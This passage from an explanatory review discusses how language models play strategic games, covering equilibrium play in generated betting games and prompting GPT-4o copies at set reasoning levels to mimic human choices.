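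In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium policy guarantees a certain average payoff against any opponent, so an agent can play well without estimating anyone's level. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested twelve models on newly generated betting games of this kind. In 27 games with a known solution, the strongest models did as well as equilibrium play would, while weaker ones lost to it. The strong models may not have been playing the equilibrium, though, because other strategies can do equally well against an equilibrium player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock also breaks even against such a player.

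Models in *GENSTRAT* tended to win by more when they were told the opponent's strategy, so they had evidently not been fully exploiting their opponents without that information. A player can avoid losing without knowing its opponent's level, but to exploit a weaker opponent it has to find out how that opponent plays.

### Giving each stand-in a level

A language model that keeps one level may be a useful stand-in for people if researchers choose the level. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) prompted copies of GPT-4o to reason at different depths, and chose the mixture that best matched people's choices in an earlier experiment. They then tested the mixture on 1,500 new games, with 4,500 people who each played one. In the average game, the mixture gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the prompts, and 1.48 times as much as a cognitive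 hierarchy model did.

Mixing models with different settings matters because copies of one model are too alike. In Teo's data, raising the randomness of a model's output spread its answers around one typical choice, whereas people's choices formed several clusters. Pooling the different models brought the spread of answers close to the spread of people's choices.

Manning and Horton tested only how people play a game the first time. The students in Gill and Rosokha's experiment shifted towards level 2 over 25 games, and language-model agents standing in for people would probably not reproduce a shift like that if their prompts held them at one level.
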